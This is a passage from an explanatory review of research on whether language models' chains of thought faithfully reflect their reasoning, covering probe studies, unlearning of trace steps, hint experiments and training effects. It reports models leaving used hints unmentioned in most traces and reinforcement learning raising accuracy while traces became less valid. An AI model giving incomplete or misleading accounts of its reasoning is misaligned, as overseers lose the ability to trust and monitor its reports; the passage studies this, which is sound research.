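When DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% from the start, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text "performative". Stopping DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU once the probe reached 95% confidence would have kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. Much of the text after that point therefore contributed little to the answers.

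"Performative" may still be too strong a word for some of it. A person who is 90% sure of an answer may check it, and the check is not a performance just because it usually confirms the answer. Later reasoning can also change the answer even when confidence is high early in a trace. On another question, the model had to work out what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's confidence reached 90% for an answer that would have been right in Python 2. Then the model considered the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to the correct answer.

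Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up about 2% of the steps in traces where the probe was confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in other traces. "Wait" is therefore a modest sign of real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues could not establish whether such sentences cause a shift in the activations or follow one. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations tended to come after a shift, whereas in GPT-OSS they tended to come before one. The order also depended on how the researchers defined a shift.

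In other cases, a probe can read the decision only at the end of the trace. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that could either act or abstain. For the first three-quarters of the trace, the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68, hardly better than a prediction from the text alone. At the end, it scored 0.976. But it could have been detecting a conclusion the model had just written, so this result cannot show that the model decided before writing it.

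### Removing a fact from the weights

Deleting a sentence from a trace leaves the same information in the model's weights. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to remove it from the weights too. They trained the model to make the content of one trace sentence less likely, then asked the original question again without a trace. If the answer changed, the model had probably been relying on that information.

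They tested four small models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model and the questions, 22% to 71% of traces contained at least one such sentence. On average, the models kept about 95% or more of their answers to other questions, so the training had not simply damaged them. People's ratings of how well a sentence supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with how much its removal mattered.

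This method tests whether the model relies on the information a sentence expresses, but not whether writing the sentence helps, because the model answers the final question without a trace. Tutek and colleagues also had to leave out questions that the model answered differently with and without a trace, where the written steps were most likely to matter.

### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers often test whether a model reports its reasoning accurately by putting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. Šekrst cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues that used six kinds of hint. The rate at which reasoning models acknowledged using a hint was often below 20%. Reinforcement learning raised the rate at first, but it soon levelled off.

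*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reports similar results from three small models. In at least 80% of cases where a hint changed the answer, the trace did not mention the hint. But Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving something out is different from giving a false account, because no short text could list everything that influenced a network. When they replaced the trace with an ellipsis, some answers changed, up to 60% in one setting, so traces that omitted the hint could still help determine the answer.

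They also generated many traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma-3-4B would mention it was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that single traces are incomplete rather than deceptive. This is less reassuring for users, because they normally see only one trace. Generating more traces made little difference when the hint was hidden in the formatting.

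Macar and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with the colleague's figure to test what these traces do. They gave a reasoning model exam questions with a professor's wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that reached this answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the professor's opinion from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the trace, and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. The effect usually built up gradually rather than coming from a single sentence.

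The traces therefore left out an important cause of the answer but still transmitted its influence. Part of this effect is expected, because the researchers chose traces that ended in the professor's answer, and any such trace would tend to lead to that answer. But the professor's opinion was no longer in the prompt, so only the sentences could have carried its influence. They did so partly because the model questioned itself less, with the word "Wait" appearing 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

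### Why the results differ

A model needs a trace less when it can find the answer in one pass, so a question's difficulty depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's on seven of eight tasks. The trace also mattered more for sums with more numbers. Boppana and colleagues found that probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's answers earlier than those of smaller models trained on its output.

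This makes it risky to apply a percentage from one model to another. A stronger model may recall answers that a weaker one has to work out, so its traces on the same questions will seem to contribute less to its answers. People also give stronger models harder problems, where the traces may be necessary again.

Training also affects how often correct solutions have valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions, whether or not their traces were valid. In their models for open mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Validity rose slightly in their other main model, so rewarding only the answer does not always make traces less valid.

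Training examples influence traces more directly. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* compared models trained on different solutions to the same kind of problem. When the examples included only the necessary steps, 99.9% of the model's traces did too. When the examples showed calculations for every quantity in the problem, the model wrote an average of 2.5 unnecessary ones, and only 40% of its traces had none. A trace may therefore include an unnecessary sentence because similar sentences appeared in training.

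Šekrst cites a study by Sathyanarayanan and colleagues in which the influence of traces depended more on how much computation a problem needed and how the model had been trained than on the model's size. Models trained for reasoning relied on their traces more, while larger models without such training often bypassed them. This is encouraging for current reasoning models. Boppana and colleagues point out that a reward for correct answers usually favours relevant and accurate text. But it gives a model no reason to be brief, or to reveal that it reached its conclusion several paragraphs earlier.
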